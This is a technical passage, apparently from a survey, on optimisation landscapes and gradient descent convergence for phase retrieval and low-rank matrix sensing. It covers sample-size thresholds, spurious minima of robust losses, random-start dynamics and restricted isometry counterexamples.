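Liu and colleagues prove that the smallest curvature within a distance of order √(log m / n) of x* is at most C − c(n log m)/m for constants C and c. If m grows more slowly than n log n, this bound tends to −∞, so a proof cannot rely on convexity near x*. In a numerical search with m = 5n, they found negative curvature within distance 0.1 of x* once n exceeded about 10,000.

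Gradient descent would still converge under one-point convexity, a weaker property than convexity. It requires only that ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ is at least a positive constant times ‖x − x*‖², so that a small gradient step always moves closer to x*. Liu and colleagues show that this property also fails in a small ball around x* when m grows more slowly than n log n. It fails at the point x further along a₁ where a₁ᵀx = −t/2, with t = a₁ᵀx*. The ratio of ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ to ‖x − x*‖² there is about 2 − t²n/(4m), which is negative when m is below about ¼n log m. A small gradient step from that point then moves away from x*.

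None of this shows that a spurious minimum exists, because the gradient is not zero at these points. Liu and colleagues also show that if m/n tends to infinity, however slowly, one-point convexity holds at all distances from x* between a small constant and a radius that shrinks to zero. A run that enters this zone gets arbitrarily close to x* as n grows. For m between n and n log n, the open question is therefore only whether a spurious minimum lies within that shrinking radius.

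An early version of *Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval* (2024), by Fougereux, Josz and Li, claimed a sample size that Liu and colleagues' result rules out. They traced the error to a false inequality about random tensors and withdrew the claim. Their remaining theorem assumes that the average of the fourth-order products of the measurement vectors is within a small constant of its Gaussian value in every direction. Under this assumption, the landscape is benign, and gradient descent converges to a solution from almost every start, provided the step sizes are small enough for that start and have an infinite sum. They also prove that the iterates stay bounded, which the general theorems on avoiding saddles do not establish. For Gaussian vectors, however, their assumption requires m of order n², by the calculation of B above.

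### Evidence that a multiple of n is enough

Gaussian phase retrieval does not inherently need the logarithmic factor in the sample size. For large n and real numbers, exact recovery is possible in principle once m/n exceeds 1, according to *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks* (Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues, 2020). An algorithm called approximate message passing achieves it once m/n reaches about 1.13.

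One study examined gradient flow on the quartic loss, with x restricted to a sphere of the correct radius. For comparison, it also ran gradient flow on shuffled measurements, which contain no signal, and recorded the loss at which those runs stalled. With true measurements and n = 16,384, runs at m/n = 6 also failed to reach zero loss, only some runs at 12 succeeded, and runs at 18 and 24 quickly found the solution. In a run with n = 2,048 and m/n = 10, the loss first settled near the level where the shuffled runs had stalled. One eigenvalue of the Hessian then separated from the rest and became negative, and the run followed its eigenvector to the solution.

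This separation is called a BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who found it in random matrices. Once the hidden signal exceeds a critical strength, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and its eigenvector points partly towards the signal, whereas a weaker signal has no visible effect on the extreme eigenvalues. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculate that the stalling points become unstable in this way at m/n ≈ 13.8, using an approximate form of the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. In separate simulations with n from 32 to 8,192, a large fraction of runs succeeded at m/n below about 7. The team could not explain the gap or say whether it would persist for larger n.

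Simulations find only the minima that gradient descent reaches. In *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes* (February 2026), Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli estimate the total number of minima. They restrict x to the sphere and divide each squared error by 0.01 + yᵢ, which reduces the influence of large measurements. They use the Kac–Rice formula, which gives the average number of critical points as an integral over x. The integrand is the probability density of a zero gradient at x times the average absolute determinant of the Hessian there, given that the gradient is zero.

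For large n, the average number of minima with a given overlap xᵀx* behaves like eˢⁿ for some s. If s is negative, the average tends to zero, so there are almost surely no such minima. A positive s is weaker evidence that such minima exist, because a few unusual data sets with many minima can dominate the average. Maillard and colleagues bound the average from above by counting critical points at which almost no eigenvalues of the Hessian are negative and f does not curve down along x*, which include every local minimum.

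At points perpendicular to x*, where random starts in high dimension lie, this upper bound on s becomes negative at m/n ≈ 7.5. Without the condition on the curvature along x*, it would stay positive at every ratio. The minima probably disappear at a lower ratio, because the count does not exclude points with a single negative eigenvalue. Maillard and colleagues therefore check separately for a BBP transition. As m/n increases, the predicted minima with the highest loss become unstable first, at about 2.8, and those with the lowest loss at about 4.4. At 6.5 the formula still predicts about e^(0.007n) minima, but all of these points have a downward direction towards the signal. In simulations with n = 512, gradient descent from starts perpendicular to x* began to succeed close to the ratio at which the most numerous minima become unstable.

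These results suggest that m/n between about 4 and 14 is enough, depending on the loss and the definition of success. But the count by Maillard and colleagues uses calculations at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. It also concerns the normalised loss, for which mathematicians had already proved that order n samples suffice. That proof relies on a feature that the plain quartic loss lacks.

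The question for the plain quartic remained open in September 2026. The June 2026 revision of McRae's *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025) still gives n log n as the best proved sample size, and McRae considers an improvement unlikely without fundamentally different arguments. The introduction to *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval*, from September, gives the same bound.

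### Losses that limit large measurements

The normalised loss shows how to remove the logarithm. With the factor ¼ of the quartic loss, measurement i contributes

(3(aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)/(0.01 + yᵢ)

to the curvature in place of 3(aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ. This is never below −1, however large yᵢ is. Along its own vector, a single measurement can therefore lower the curvature by at most about n/m, compared with 2(n log m)/m before, and a constant multiple of n makes that harmless.

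Fougereux and colleagues list three modified losses that have benign landscapes with order n samples and grow only quadratically for large x. The table also includes the quartic loss and the amplitude loss, which compares |aᵢᵀx| with √yᵢ and has a kink wherever aᵢᵀx = 0.

| Loss | Measurements proved sufficient | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Quartic | n log n | nothing in the loss, but it needs more data |
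| Truncated quartic | n | the influence of large errors; the user must choose where to truncate |
| Quartic divided by a quadratic | n | the equal weighting of measurements |
| Smoothed amplitude | n | the exact amplitude error near the kinks; the user must choose a smoothing width |
| Amplitude, not smoothed | n, with a constant number of extra columns | a gradient at every point, and the small size of the search |

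The change in weighting matters when the data are noisy. Dividing by 0.01 + yᵢ gives a measurement of zero a weight of 100 and a measurement of 10 a weight of about 0.1, so if every measurement has noise of the same size, errors in the weakest measurements count most.

McRae cites experiments in which the amplitude loss gave smaller reconstruction errors, converged faster and needed fewer measurements than the quartic loss. The amplitude loss is also close to the likelihood of a Poisson model, which suits detectors that count photons. McRae proves his landscape result for the unsmoothed loss only when the factor has extra columns (covered in the section on extra rank). He says it is unclear whether the single-column version has spurious minima or whether his analysis is too weak to exclude them. He also replaces the absolute values with extra variables restricted to spheres, which makes the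 problem smooth and gives nearly the same guarantee.

### Measurements through coded masks

In a real diffraction experiment, the detector records the squared magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients of the light leaving the specimen. One pattern usually does not determine the specimen, so experimenters repeat the measurement with different masks in the beam. Each mask gives n measurements, so L masks give m = nL. In one theoretical model, the mask blocks each pixel with probability ½ and otherwise multiplies its light by √2 times 1, −1, i or −i, chosen at random.

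The n measurements from one mask depend on the same random choices, so the standard tools for independent measurements do not apply. Until September 2026, no theorem guaranteed a benign landscape for this model. *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* proves one for the quartic loss with L of order log n, the smallest possible order. The theorem requires a factor with many more columns than the solution, of order log⁵(2n).

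The main step is to show that, for any matrix X with no negative eigenvalues, the average squared measurement of X − M* is at least a constant times ‖X − M*‖²/log⁴(2n), where M* is the rank-one matrix that x* defines. A few measurements can be very large and spoil the estimates, so the proof sets aside the largest ones, about n/log⁴ n of them, and shows that the rest still determine the solution. The benign landscape then follows from this inequality by McRae's general theorem. The guarantee holds with high probability for one specimen chosen independently of the masks.

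The bound on the number of columns is too large to be practical. For an image with a million pixels, log⁵(2n) is about 640,000, before multiplying by any constant. At that width the factor would have about 64% as many entries as the million-by-million matrix it is meant to replace. With Gaussian measurements, McRae's result for the quartic loss requires only about log n columns when m is of order n. Nobody has proved a benign landscape for coded masks when the factor has a single column, which uses the least memory.

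### The absolute-value loss

Squaring the errors gives a corrupted measurement a large influence. The robust loss

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ |(aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ|

reduces this influence but has a kink wherever x fits a measurement exactly. Wang, Díaz and Jiang analyse its landscape for noiseless Gaussian data in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*.

Its population loss has a benign landscape and closely resembles that of the quartic loss. The critical points are ±x*, the origin and every vector perpendicular to x* with length τ ≈ 0.44, where τ solves arctan τ + τ/(1 + τ²) = π/4. Averaging removes all the kinks except those at ±x*. The curvature at the origin is −2 in every direction. At the perpendicular vectors, which are saddles, it is about 1.57 along the vector itself, −1.57 along x* and zero in the remaining directions. Near ±x* the loss rises at least 2/π times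 as fast as the distance from the solution.

#### Strict saddles on a kink

The empirical loss has no Hessian at its kinks, so the usual definition of a strict saddle doesn't apply there. Davis and Drusvyatskiy introduced a replacement, the active strict saddle, for weakly convex functions, which become convex when one adds a large enough multiple of ‖x‖². At each kink, such a function has a set of slopes called subgradients. For |t| at t = 0, they are all the numbers from −1 to 1. A point is critical if zero is a subgradient there.

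A critical point is an active strict saddle if a smooth surface through it meets three conditions:

- on the surface, f is smooth;
- near the point but off the surface, the size of every subgradient stays above a fixed positive number;
- along the surface, f has a direction of negative curvature.

The function f = |x₁| − x₂² has an active strict saddle at the origin. Its surface is the line x₁ = 0. Along this line f = −x₂² curves down, and f rises with slope 1 on either side of it. An ordinary strict saddle also fits the definition, with the whole space as its surface. Several methods that use subgradients and small random perturbations avoid active strict saddles, much as perturbed gradient descent avoids ordinary ones.

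Wang, Díaz and Jiang prove that if m ≥ 2n, then with probability 1 every critical point of the empirical robust loss is either a strict local minimum or an active strict saddle. At a critical point x other than ±x*, the surface consists of the points y where aᵢᵀy = aᵢᵀx for every measurement i that x fits exactly. Each exact fit removes one dimension, so if x fits n measurements exactly, the surface is a single point and x is a sharp local minimum, meaning that the loss rises at least linearly with the distance from x.

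#### Spurious minima that more data do not remove

For every fixed dimension n ≥ 4, the probability that the empirical loss has a sharp spurious minimum stays above 0.136 in the limit of infinitely many measurements. A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let

h(t) = −t² + c|t|,

where c is the average of m independent standard Gaussian numbers. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at 0. For any m, however, c is positive with probability ½, and near zero c|t| is larger than t². The origin is then a local minimum. The loss rises until |t| = c/2, where it reaches c²/4, and then falls. With m = 10,000, c is typically about 0.01, so the valley extends 0.005 to each side and is 0.000025 deep. More data make the valley narrower and shallower, but the probability that it exists remains ½.

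The slopes of h converge to those of −t², since they differ by at most |c|. But the transfer argument also needs the Hessians to be close, and h has no Hessian at the kink, where its slope jumps however small c is. A smooth random term such as ct would only move the maximum to t = c/2 and leave its curvature at −2.

The actual minima lie close to the sphere of population saddles. Each candidate comes from choosing n of the m measurements and a sign for each, then solving aᵢᵀx = ±aᵢᵀx*. The number of candidates grows like mⁿ, and a fraction of order 1/m of them fall in a tube of width 1/√m around the saddle sphere. A candidate in the tube is a minimum only if the kinks of its n measurements balance the combined pull of all the others. This pull has random components of order √m in n directions, but the kinks can balance only a pull of bounded size, so the probability is of order m^(−n/2).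 Multiplying the three factors gives an average of at least order m^(n/2 − 1) spurious minima, or m⁴ for n = 10.

A large average count could come from rare data sets with very many minima. Wang, Díaz and Jiang rule this out by also bounding the average of the squared count. If N is the number of minima of the chosen kind, the probability that N > 0 is at least (E[N])²/E[N²] by the Paley–Zygmund inequality, and this ratio tends to a limit of at least 0.136 whatever the dimension. They had suspected since 2021 that such minima exist, but proved it only in 2026, with help from ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, which proposed counting minima in the tube.

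Smoothing the kinks removes the problem in the example. If √(t² + w²) replaces |t|, the curvature at the origin is c/w − 2, which is negative when c < 2w. With w = 0.01 and c at its typical size of 1/√m, this happens when m exceeds 2,500. Zheng and Xue (2024) prove in *Smoothed Robust Phase Retrieval* that a smoothed version of the robust loss has no spurious minima, with high probability, when the data are exact. They also prove that the landscape is benign when a few measurements have arbitrary errors. However, smoothing removes the sharp rise around ±x* that lets subgradient methods converge quickly once they are close.

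The kinks of the amplitude loss point upward instead. Expanding (|aᵢᵀx| − √yᵢ)² gives a term −2√yᵢ|aᵢᵀx|, which has a peak where aᵢᵀx = 0. At such a point, the loss decreases along at least one of aᵢ and −aᵢ, so it can't be a local minimum. The amplitude loss may still have spurious minima, but only at points where it is smooth.

#### Whether the minima trap a run

Wang, Díaz and Jiang tested how often spurious minima occur with n = 4 and six values of m between 12 and 64. For each m, they generated 100 random problems and checked every candidate. More than half of the problems had a spurious minimum at every m, and the fraction changed little as m grew, so the true probability seems to be well above 0.136.

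In a second experiment, with n = 100, they started gradient runs near the population saddles to see whether the minima there would trap the runs. Each run began at a random point on the saddle sphere plus a random displacement of length between 1/128 and 2, then took up to 500,000 subgradient steps with added noise and shrinking step sizes. The length of the displacement hardly affected how often the runs recovered x*, but recovery rose sharply near m/n = 4 and was frequent at higher ratios. The minima may be too narrow and shallow to trap a noisy run, as in the one-dimensional example, but no theorem yet shows this. The proof that these minima exist keeps n fixed while m grows, so it does not show how common they are when n and m are both large.

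## Phase retrieval: the path of gradient descent from a random start

A benign landscape and a random start ensure that gradient descent on the quartic loss does not settle at a saddle, but they do not bound the number of steps. Chen, Ma and colleagues, in *Random Initialization and Implicit Regularization in Nonconvex Statistical Estimation*, point out that "almost surely" might mean "take forever". In practice, however, runs finish in a few hundred steps. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, explained this speed by analyzing the iterates directly instead of the landscape.

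### Two numbers that describe the run

Let x* have length 1, and suppose for now that m is unlimited, so that each step uses the population gradient (3‖x‖² − 1)x − 2(xᵀx*)x*. Split x into its component along x*, of size α = xᵀx*, and the remainder, of length β, so that ‖x‖² = α² + β². Along x* the gradient is (3‖x‖² − 1)α − 2α = −3(1 − ‖x‖²)α. In every other direction it is 3‖x‖² − 1 times the remainder. A gradient step therefore stretches or shrinks the two parts separately:

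α ← [1 + 3η(1 − α² − β²)]α

β ← [1 + η(1 − 3α² − 3β²)]β

These two numbers determine the distance to the solution, however many unknowns there are. The sign of α never changes if η is small, so we can take α to be positive. The recursion then has three fixed points: (1, 0) is the solution, (0, 0) is the local maximum, and (0, 1/√3) is the sphere of saddles.

The two factors in brackets always differ by 2η. As long as both are positive, the ratio α/β grows by a factor of at least 1 + 2η/(1 + η) at every step, so the angle between x and x* keeps shrinking. With η = 0.1, the ratio grows by at least 18% per step anywhere within distance 1.9 of the origin.

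A random start with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/n has length close to 1 and a component of about 1/√n along x*. For n = 1,000 and η = 0.1, the recursion gives the following run.

| Step | α | β | Distance to x* | Factor for α in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.636 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.590 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| 15 | 0.301 | 0.557 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
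| 20 | 0.633 | 0.455 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| 25 | 0.921 | 0.237 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 0.991 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

The run first approaches the saddles, because β drops towards 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 while α is still tiny. It comes closest after six steps, at a distance of about 0.08, and then moves away. Near the saddles α grows by a factor of almost 1 + 2η = 1.2 per step, because the curvature along x* is −2. During the first ten steps α quadruples, but the distance to the solution falls only from 1.39 to 1.05. At step 19, α passes 0.5.

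With a million unknowns, α starts near 0.001 instead of 0.03. Growing by a factor of 1.2 per step, it takes another 19 steps to make up this factor of 32, so it passes 0.5 at about step 38. Each thousandfold increase in n adds the same 19 steps, so the length of this stage grows like log n. Gradient descent took exponential time on the chain of saddles that Du and colleagues built because each saddle shrank the components needed later. Here it needs only one component, α, which grows whenever ‖x‖ is below 1.

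### The theorem and the simulations

For the empirical loss, Chen, Chi and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a small constant step size η stays close to this recursion. With high probability, it comes within a small constant distance γ of x* or −x* after order log n steps. Each later step multiplies the error by at most 1 − η/2, so reaching accuracy ε takes order log n + log(1/ε) steps. Each step takes about as long as reading the data once, so the total running time is within a logarithmic factor of the time needed to read the data.

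The theorem requires a start that is independent of the data, with length within a relative error of 1/log n of the correct one and |α| at least 1/√(n log n). A Gaussian start violates the condition on α about one time in five at n = 10⁶, and this probability falls only like 1/√(log n). The recursion suggests that such starts are only slower, since an α ten times smaller adds 13 steps at η = 0.1. A user who does not know the length of x* can estimate it as the square root of the average measurement and pick the direction at random. Chen, Chi and colleagues prove the same guarantee for that start.

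The theorem also requires m ≥ Cn log¹³ m, which for C = 1 and n = 1,000 means about 10²⁶ measurements. Chen, Chi and colleagues expect that sharper probability estimates would remove some of the logarithmic factors. In their simulations, m = 10n was enough for n = 100, 200, 500, 800 and 1,000, with η = 0.1. The error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps and then fell geometrically, and the estimate reached five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps.

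With unlimited data the recursion would reach that accuracy after about 70 steps, because β shrinks by 20% per step near the solution. The difference comes from the flattest direction at x*. The Hessian at x* is (2/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ. Its smallest eigenvalue is 2 with unlimited data, but about 0.57 for m = 10n and large n, by the standard formula for the edge of such a random matrix's spectrum. The error in that direction therefore shrinks by 6% per step, and reaching five digits takes close to 200 steps.

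### Why the run behaves as if the data were fresh

The difficult part of the proof is showing that the empirical gradient stays close to the population gradient along the run. This would be easy if x were independent of the aᵢ. The empirical gradient's component along x* would then fluctuate by about 1/√m, up to logarithms, while α is at least about 1/√n. The fluctuation would therefore be negligible once m exceeded n by enough logarithmic factors.

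After one step, however, x depends on every aᵢ, and the fluctuations are far larger at some points. For example, let ξᵢ be the sign of aᵢᵀx*, and construct x by summing the vectors ξᵢaᵢ, removing the component along x*, and scaling the result to length 1. For m = 10n this x lines up slightly with every ξᵢaᵢ, and the empirical gradient along x* is about 0.28 instead of 0. At n = 1,000 a single step with η = 0.1 would lower α by 0.028, almost all of its starting value. The proof therefore cannot rely on a bound that covers every x in the region, and has to show that gradient descent never reaches such points.

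Chen, Chi and colleagues do this with a leave-one-out argument, which compares the real run with hypothetical runs that start at the same point but leave out a little of the data.

- For each measurement l, one run omits (a_l, y_l). Its iterates are independent of a_l, so their product with a_l is at most of order √(log m). Since the loss averages m terms, removing one hardly changes the run, and the bound carries over to the real iterates. With n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, a vector of length 1 pointing along a_l would have a product of about 32, whereas the largest product with an independent vector is about 4.
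- Another run replaces the sign of every aᵢᵀx* with the toss of a coin. This leaves all the measurements unchanged, because yᵢ is the square of aᵢᵀx*. Its iterates are independent of the true signs ξᵢ, so they cannot line up with the sum in the example above.
- The remaining runs do both, which lets the proof use the two kinds of independence together.

The proof is by induction on the step t. If the runs are close at step t, the fluctuations are small, so α and β follow the recursion into step t + 1, and the runs are still close there. The gap between the real run and the random-sign run grows, but no faster than α, up to a bounded factor. If m is large enough, the gap therefore remains a small fraction of α throughout the order log n steps of the first stage. The imaginary runs are needed only in the proof, to show that the real run, which reuses the same data at every step, moves as it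 would with new data each time.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) give a simpler proof in *Convergence Analysis of Reshaped Wirtinger Flow with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*. They split the measurements into order log n blocks and use a new block at each step of the first stage, so each iterate is independent of the block used next. They study the amplitude loss, whose gradient jumps at its kinks, and prove convergence in the same order log n + log(1/ε) steps, with m of order n log² n log³ m in total. The population recursion for this loss has its own saddles at β = 2/π ≈ 0.64, near which α grows by a factor of 1 + η per step, or 1.5 at the step size of 0.5 used in their experiments. Because of the splitting, each early step uses only a fraction of the data, and most users would rather reuse all of it.

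### The general bound for the same problem

Perturbed gradient descent also has a guarantee for phase retrieval, since the landscape is benign. Chen, Chi and colleagues calculate the resulting bound when m is of order n times logarithmic factors. The Lipschitz constants of the gradient and the Hessian, L and ρ, are both of order n, while the strict-saddle constants θ and γ do not depend on n. To rule out the saddles, the tolerance ε has to be about γ²/ρ, which is of order 1/n. The bound of L/ε² steps is therefore of order n³, and the bound for the accelerated version is still of order n²·⁵. For n = 1,000, the n³ bound is a billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with the 200 steps in the simulations.

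Most of the gap comes from points that the run never reaches. The loss is most sharply curved at points that line up with one of the measurement vectors. At x = aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖, measurement i alone contributes about 3n²/m to the curvature along aᵢ, which is 300 for n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, so a safe step size there is around 1/300. On the actual path, (aᵢᵀx)² is at most about 18, a single measurement contributes at most about 5.5, and a step size of 0.1 is safe. The general bound also assumes that each step near a saddle makes only the smallest guaranteed progress, whereas the run has a component along x* from the start and keeps enlarging it, so it needs no added noise.

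The general theory is correct here, but it does not identify which points matter. Its advantage is that it holds for any start, including one exactly on a saddle, where the recursion gives α = 0 at every step.

### Convergence without a count of steps

The convergence proof by Fougereux and colleagues avoids the recursion, is much shorter, and also covers complex vectors. It divides space into three overlapping regions: one where the gradient is never zero, one where the loss curves downward along x*, and one around the solutions where every critical point is a solution. Because gradient flow stays bounded, a general theorem by Josz then gives convergence.

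The proof gives no time bound. Fougereux and colleagues explain that the loss drops by a fixed amount per step where the gradient is large, but that they cannot rule out a run returning repeatedly to the region of negative curvature. In the population recursion this cannot happen, because α/β grows steadily, so a run that has turned towards x* never turns back. The leave-one-out argument extends this result to the empirical loss, but it requires a long proof and Gaussian data.

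Their experiments are small but include distant starts. With four complex unknowns, they drew 20 starts with coordinates between −10 and 10 for each sample size. Five runs failed at m = 10, one failed at m = 20, and none failed at 30 or 40. They estimate that about 10n measurements are enough in practice. The condition in their theorem requires far more. In a separate computation, it took about 2,000n measurements to bring the fourth-order products within 0.4 of their Gaussian values.

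### A constant number of measurements per unknown

If m is a fixed multiple of n, the leave-one-out argument no longer applies as it stands, because the noise along x* is about as large as the component α that the argument has to preserve. Chen, Shen and Xu (2026) solved this problem for a different algorithm in *Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*. Approximate message passing alternates between estimating the m products aᵢᵀx* and estimating the n unknowns. At each step it subtracts a correction that cancels most of the effect of reusing the same data.

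In units where the noise in the estimate has a fixed size, the component along x* starts at about 1/√n. Each early step multiplies it by √(2m/n) and adds a random error of about √(5/n). The first errors are typically larger than the component, so the proof cannot treat them as small. It shows that when m/n exceeds ½, which makes the multiplier greater than 1, the process amplifies whatever component the errors leave. After order log n steps, the component reaches about n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, and the errors no longer matter. It then grows steadily to a constant size.

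The result depends on m/n. Below ½, no method can find an estimate correlated with x* when the entries of x* are Gaussian. Between ½ and about 1.13, the correlation levels off at a value that rises with m/n to 0.92. Above 1.13, the algorithm reaches any fixed accuracy in order log n steps. Chen, Shen and Xu thus show that a random start can match the thresholds of a spectral start, which uses the leading eigenvector of a weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. They also show that the early steps of the algorithm approximately compute that eigenvector. They leave open which thresholds hold for gradient descent and other methods that use only gradients.

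#### Where gradient descent gets trapped

The physicists Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, estimate how gradient descent behaves on a sphere, with each squared error divided by 1 + yᵢ. Once m/n exceeds 1.13, the Hessian at a random start has a downward direction that points partly towards x*. The value 1.13 depends on the loss, so its agreement with the threshold of message passing is weak evidence of a connection. As the loss falls, the downward direction loses its correlation with x*. A run that has not gained a sizeable α by then ends in a bad minimum.

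With infinitely many unknowns, α never grows fast enough for the run to avoid being trapped, because it starts at about 1/√n and takes a time of order log n to reach a constant size. The run then succeeds only if m/n is above 6.55, where the bad minima that trap it turn into saddles with a single downward direction, towards x*. For realistic n, however, log n is small, and α can grow fast enough. Bonnaire and colleagues show a run with n = 2,048 and m/n = 3.1 that recovers the signal, although the trapping minima are still stable at that ratio.

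The result from Bonnaire and colleagues may explain why Sarao Mannelli and colleagues saw simulations with finite n succeed at lower ratios than the calculation for infinitely many unknowns predicted. If Bonnaire and colleagues are right, the ratio that works in practice grows slowly, with log n, so a ratio measured on small problems may be too low for large ones.

*Phase transition of descending phase retrieval algorithms* (Stojnic, 2025) covers all methods that keep lowering the loss. Stojnic fixes the length of x and its overlap with x* and calculates the smallest loss that any such x can have. These smallest losses form a surface over length and overlap. Stojnic predicts success when every descent on this surface leads to the solution, which happens once m/n passes a threshold. In simulations with n = 300, a method that alternates plain gradient descent with a barrier version came fairly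 close to the predictions.

The predicted threshold may be too low for plain gradient descent from a random start. The surface records only the lowest loss at each position, so it leaves out features that can stop a run, such as the bad minima that Bonnaire and colleagues describe. Random starts also seem to need somewhat more data than spectral ones. For the smoothed amplitude loss, *Solving phase retrieval with random initial guess* (2021) uses m = 4n in its experiments with random starts and m = 2.5n with spectral starts.

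### Other kinds of data

The recursion closes on two numbers only because the Gaussian vectors aᵢ have the same variance in every direction. In *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025) let the variance fall as a power law, with the j-th coordinate of each aᵢ having variance λⱼ proportional to 1/jᵃ for some a > 1. Many real data sets, including images and text embeddings, have roughly this kind of spectrum. Let Q be the diagonal matrix of the variances. The population loss is still benign and still depends on only two numbers, xᵀQx and xᵀQx*. But their rates of change involve xᵀQ²x and xᵀQ²x*, whose rates of change involve Q³, and so on.

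Braun and colleagues analyse gradient flow on this loss in three phases. Escaping the saddles takes time of order log n, and is faster when a is larger because a few high-variance directions dominate. After that, progress is slow. Bringing xᵀQx and xᵀQx* within ε of their final values takes time of at most order ε^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/ε), or ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) for a = 2, compared with order log(1/ε) when the variances are equal.

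The error in x barely changes during these two phases, because most coordinates have low variance. Once xᵀQx and xᵀQx* are both close to 1, coordinate i approaches its true value at a rate of 8λᵢ. For a = 2, the thousandth coordinate therefore takes a million times as long as the first. The loss can be close to zero long before x is close to x*, so a user who needs x and not just good predictions can stop too early. Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern in stochastic gradient descent with a new sample at every step. For a > 1, the error fell much more slowly than with equal variances, where it decayed exponentially.

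There is much less theory about random starts for measurements that imitate real optics. *Structured Random Models for Phase Retrieval with Optical Diffusers* (2025) describes gradient descent as lacking convergence guarantees for phase retrieval and uses a spectral start to improve its convergence in practice. The proofs that do exist tend to depend on a carefully chosen start. *The Fusion Frame Phase Retrieval* (2026) replaces the vectors aᵢ with projections onto random low-dimensional subspaces. It proves that the error shrinks geometrically with m of order n log² n, but only from a starting point that a two-stage procedure has placed near the solution.

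## Matrix sensing: how close to distance-preserving the measurements must be

The landscape theorems for phase retrieval depend on the special form of its measurement matrices, aᵢaᵢᵀ. For more general matrices Aᵢ, a single number, the restricted isometry constant δ, can often replace such details. If the constant at rank k is δ, the measurements multiply the squared size of any matrix of rank at most k by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. An isometry is a map that preserves distances, and "restricted" refers to the limit on the rank. Without that limit, the condition would require far too many measurements. A symmetric matrix with n = 1,000 has 500,500 free entries, so with fewer measurements than that, some non-zero symmetric matrix has a measured size of zero. A symmetric matrix of rank 2 has only 1,999 free parameters, and a few thousand well-chosen measurements can keep the measured size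 of every such matrix close to its true size.

Multiplying every Aᵢ by the same factor rescales the loss without moving its critical points, so the relevant quantity is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distortion, (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). This ratio is 1.5 for δ = 1/5 and 3 for δ = 1/2.

X has r columns and M* has rank r, so the error E = XXᵀ − M* has rank at most 2r, and it is natural to measure δ at rank 2r. If that δ is below 1, the loss is zero only when E is zero, so every global minimum gives the right matrix. Ruling out spurious minima takes a smaller δ. When the whole matrix is visible, a curvature test along the line from X to the nearest copy of the solution rules them out. The same test works for partial measurements if δ is below 1/5.

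### From 1/5 to 1/2

Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro proved the first theorem of this kind in 2016, and the threshold of 1/5 comes from their work and the follow-up by Ge and colleagues. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, found a counterexample at δ = 1/2. They also tested random pairs of solutions and wrong points for three hours at each problem size and found no counterexample at any smaller δ. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that 1/2 is the exact threshold when M* has rank 1.

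They prove this by looking for the best possible counterexample. For a fixed solution z, with M* = zzᵀ, and a wrong point x, they consider the smallest δ among all measurements that make x a second-order stationary point. If this minimum is at least 1/2 for every such x and z, no measurements with δ < 1/2 have a spurious second-order stationary point.

The search is tractable because it varies the measurements and keeps x fixed. The loss depends on the Aᵢ only through the matrix H of measured inner products between pairs of entries, and at a fixed x the gradient and the Hessian are linear in H. Requiring the gradient to be zero therefore gives linear equations in H, and requiring the Hessian to have no negative eigenvalue gives a convex constraint.

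The restricted isometry condition is difficult to work with, because even checking it for given measurements is NP-hard. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei replace it with a stricter, convex condition that bounds the distortion of all matrices, whatever their rank. They prove that the smallest distortion at which a counterexample exists is the same under both conditions. The least distorted counterexample changes only the sizes of matrices whose rows and columns lie in the span of x and z. These matrices have rank at most 2r, so both conditions place the same bound on their distortion.

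For rank 1, this leaves a two-dimensional problem whose solution has a lower bound that depends only on the lengths of x and z and the angle between them.

| Wrong point x | δ must be at least |
|---|---|
| perpendicular to z, with half its squared length | 0.50 |
| perpendicular to z, same length | 0.71 |
| 30° from z, same length | 0.94 |
| 10° from z, same length | 0.99 |

The first row gives the threshold, which is the minimum over all x. The other rows show that a spurious minimum can be close to the solution only if the measurements are very distorted.

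### A counterexample with two unknowns

The 2018 example has M* = diag(1, 0), so the solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). There are three measurement matrices:

- A₁ = diag(√2, 1/√2);
- A₂, with zeros on the diagonal and √(3/2) in both other places;
- A₃ = diag(0, √(3/2)).

Let the error xxᵀ − M* have diagonal entries p and s and off-diagonal entry q. The sum of the squared residuals works out to

3(p² + s² + 2q²) − (p − s)².

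The first term is three times the true squared size of the error. The second reduces it only along the direction diag(1, −1), where the measured squared size equals the true one. The ratio of the largest distortion to the smallest is therefore 3, which gives δ = 1/2.

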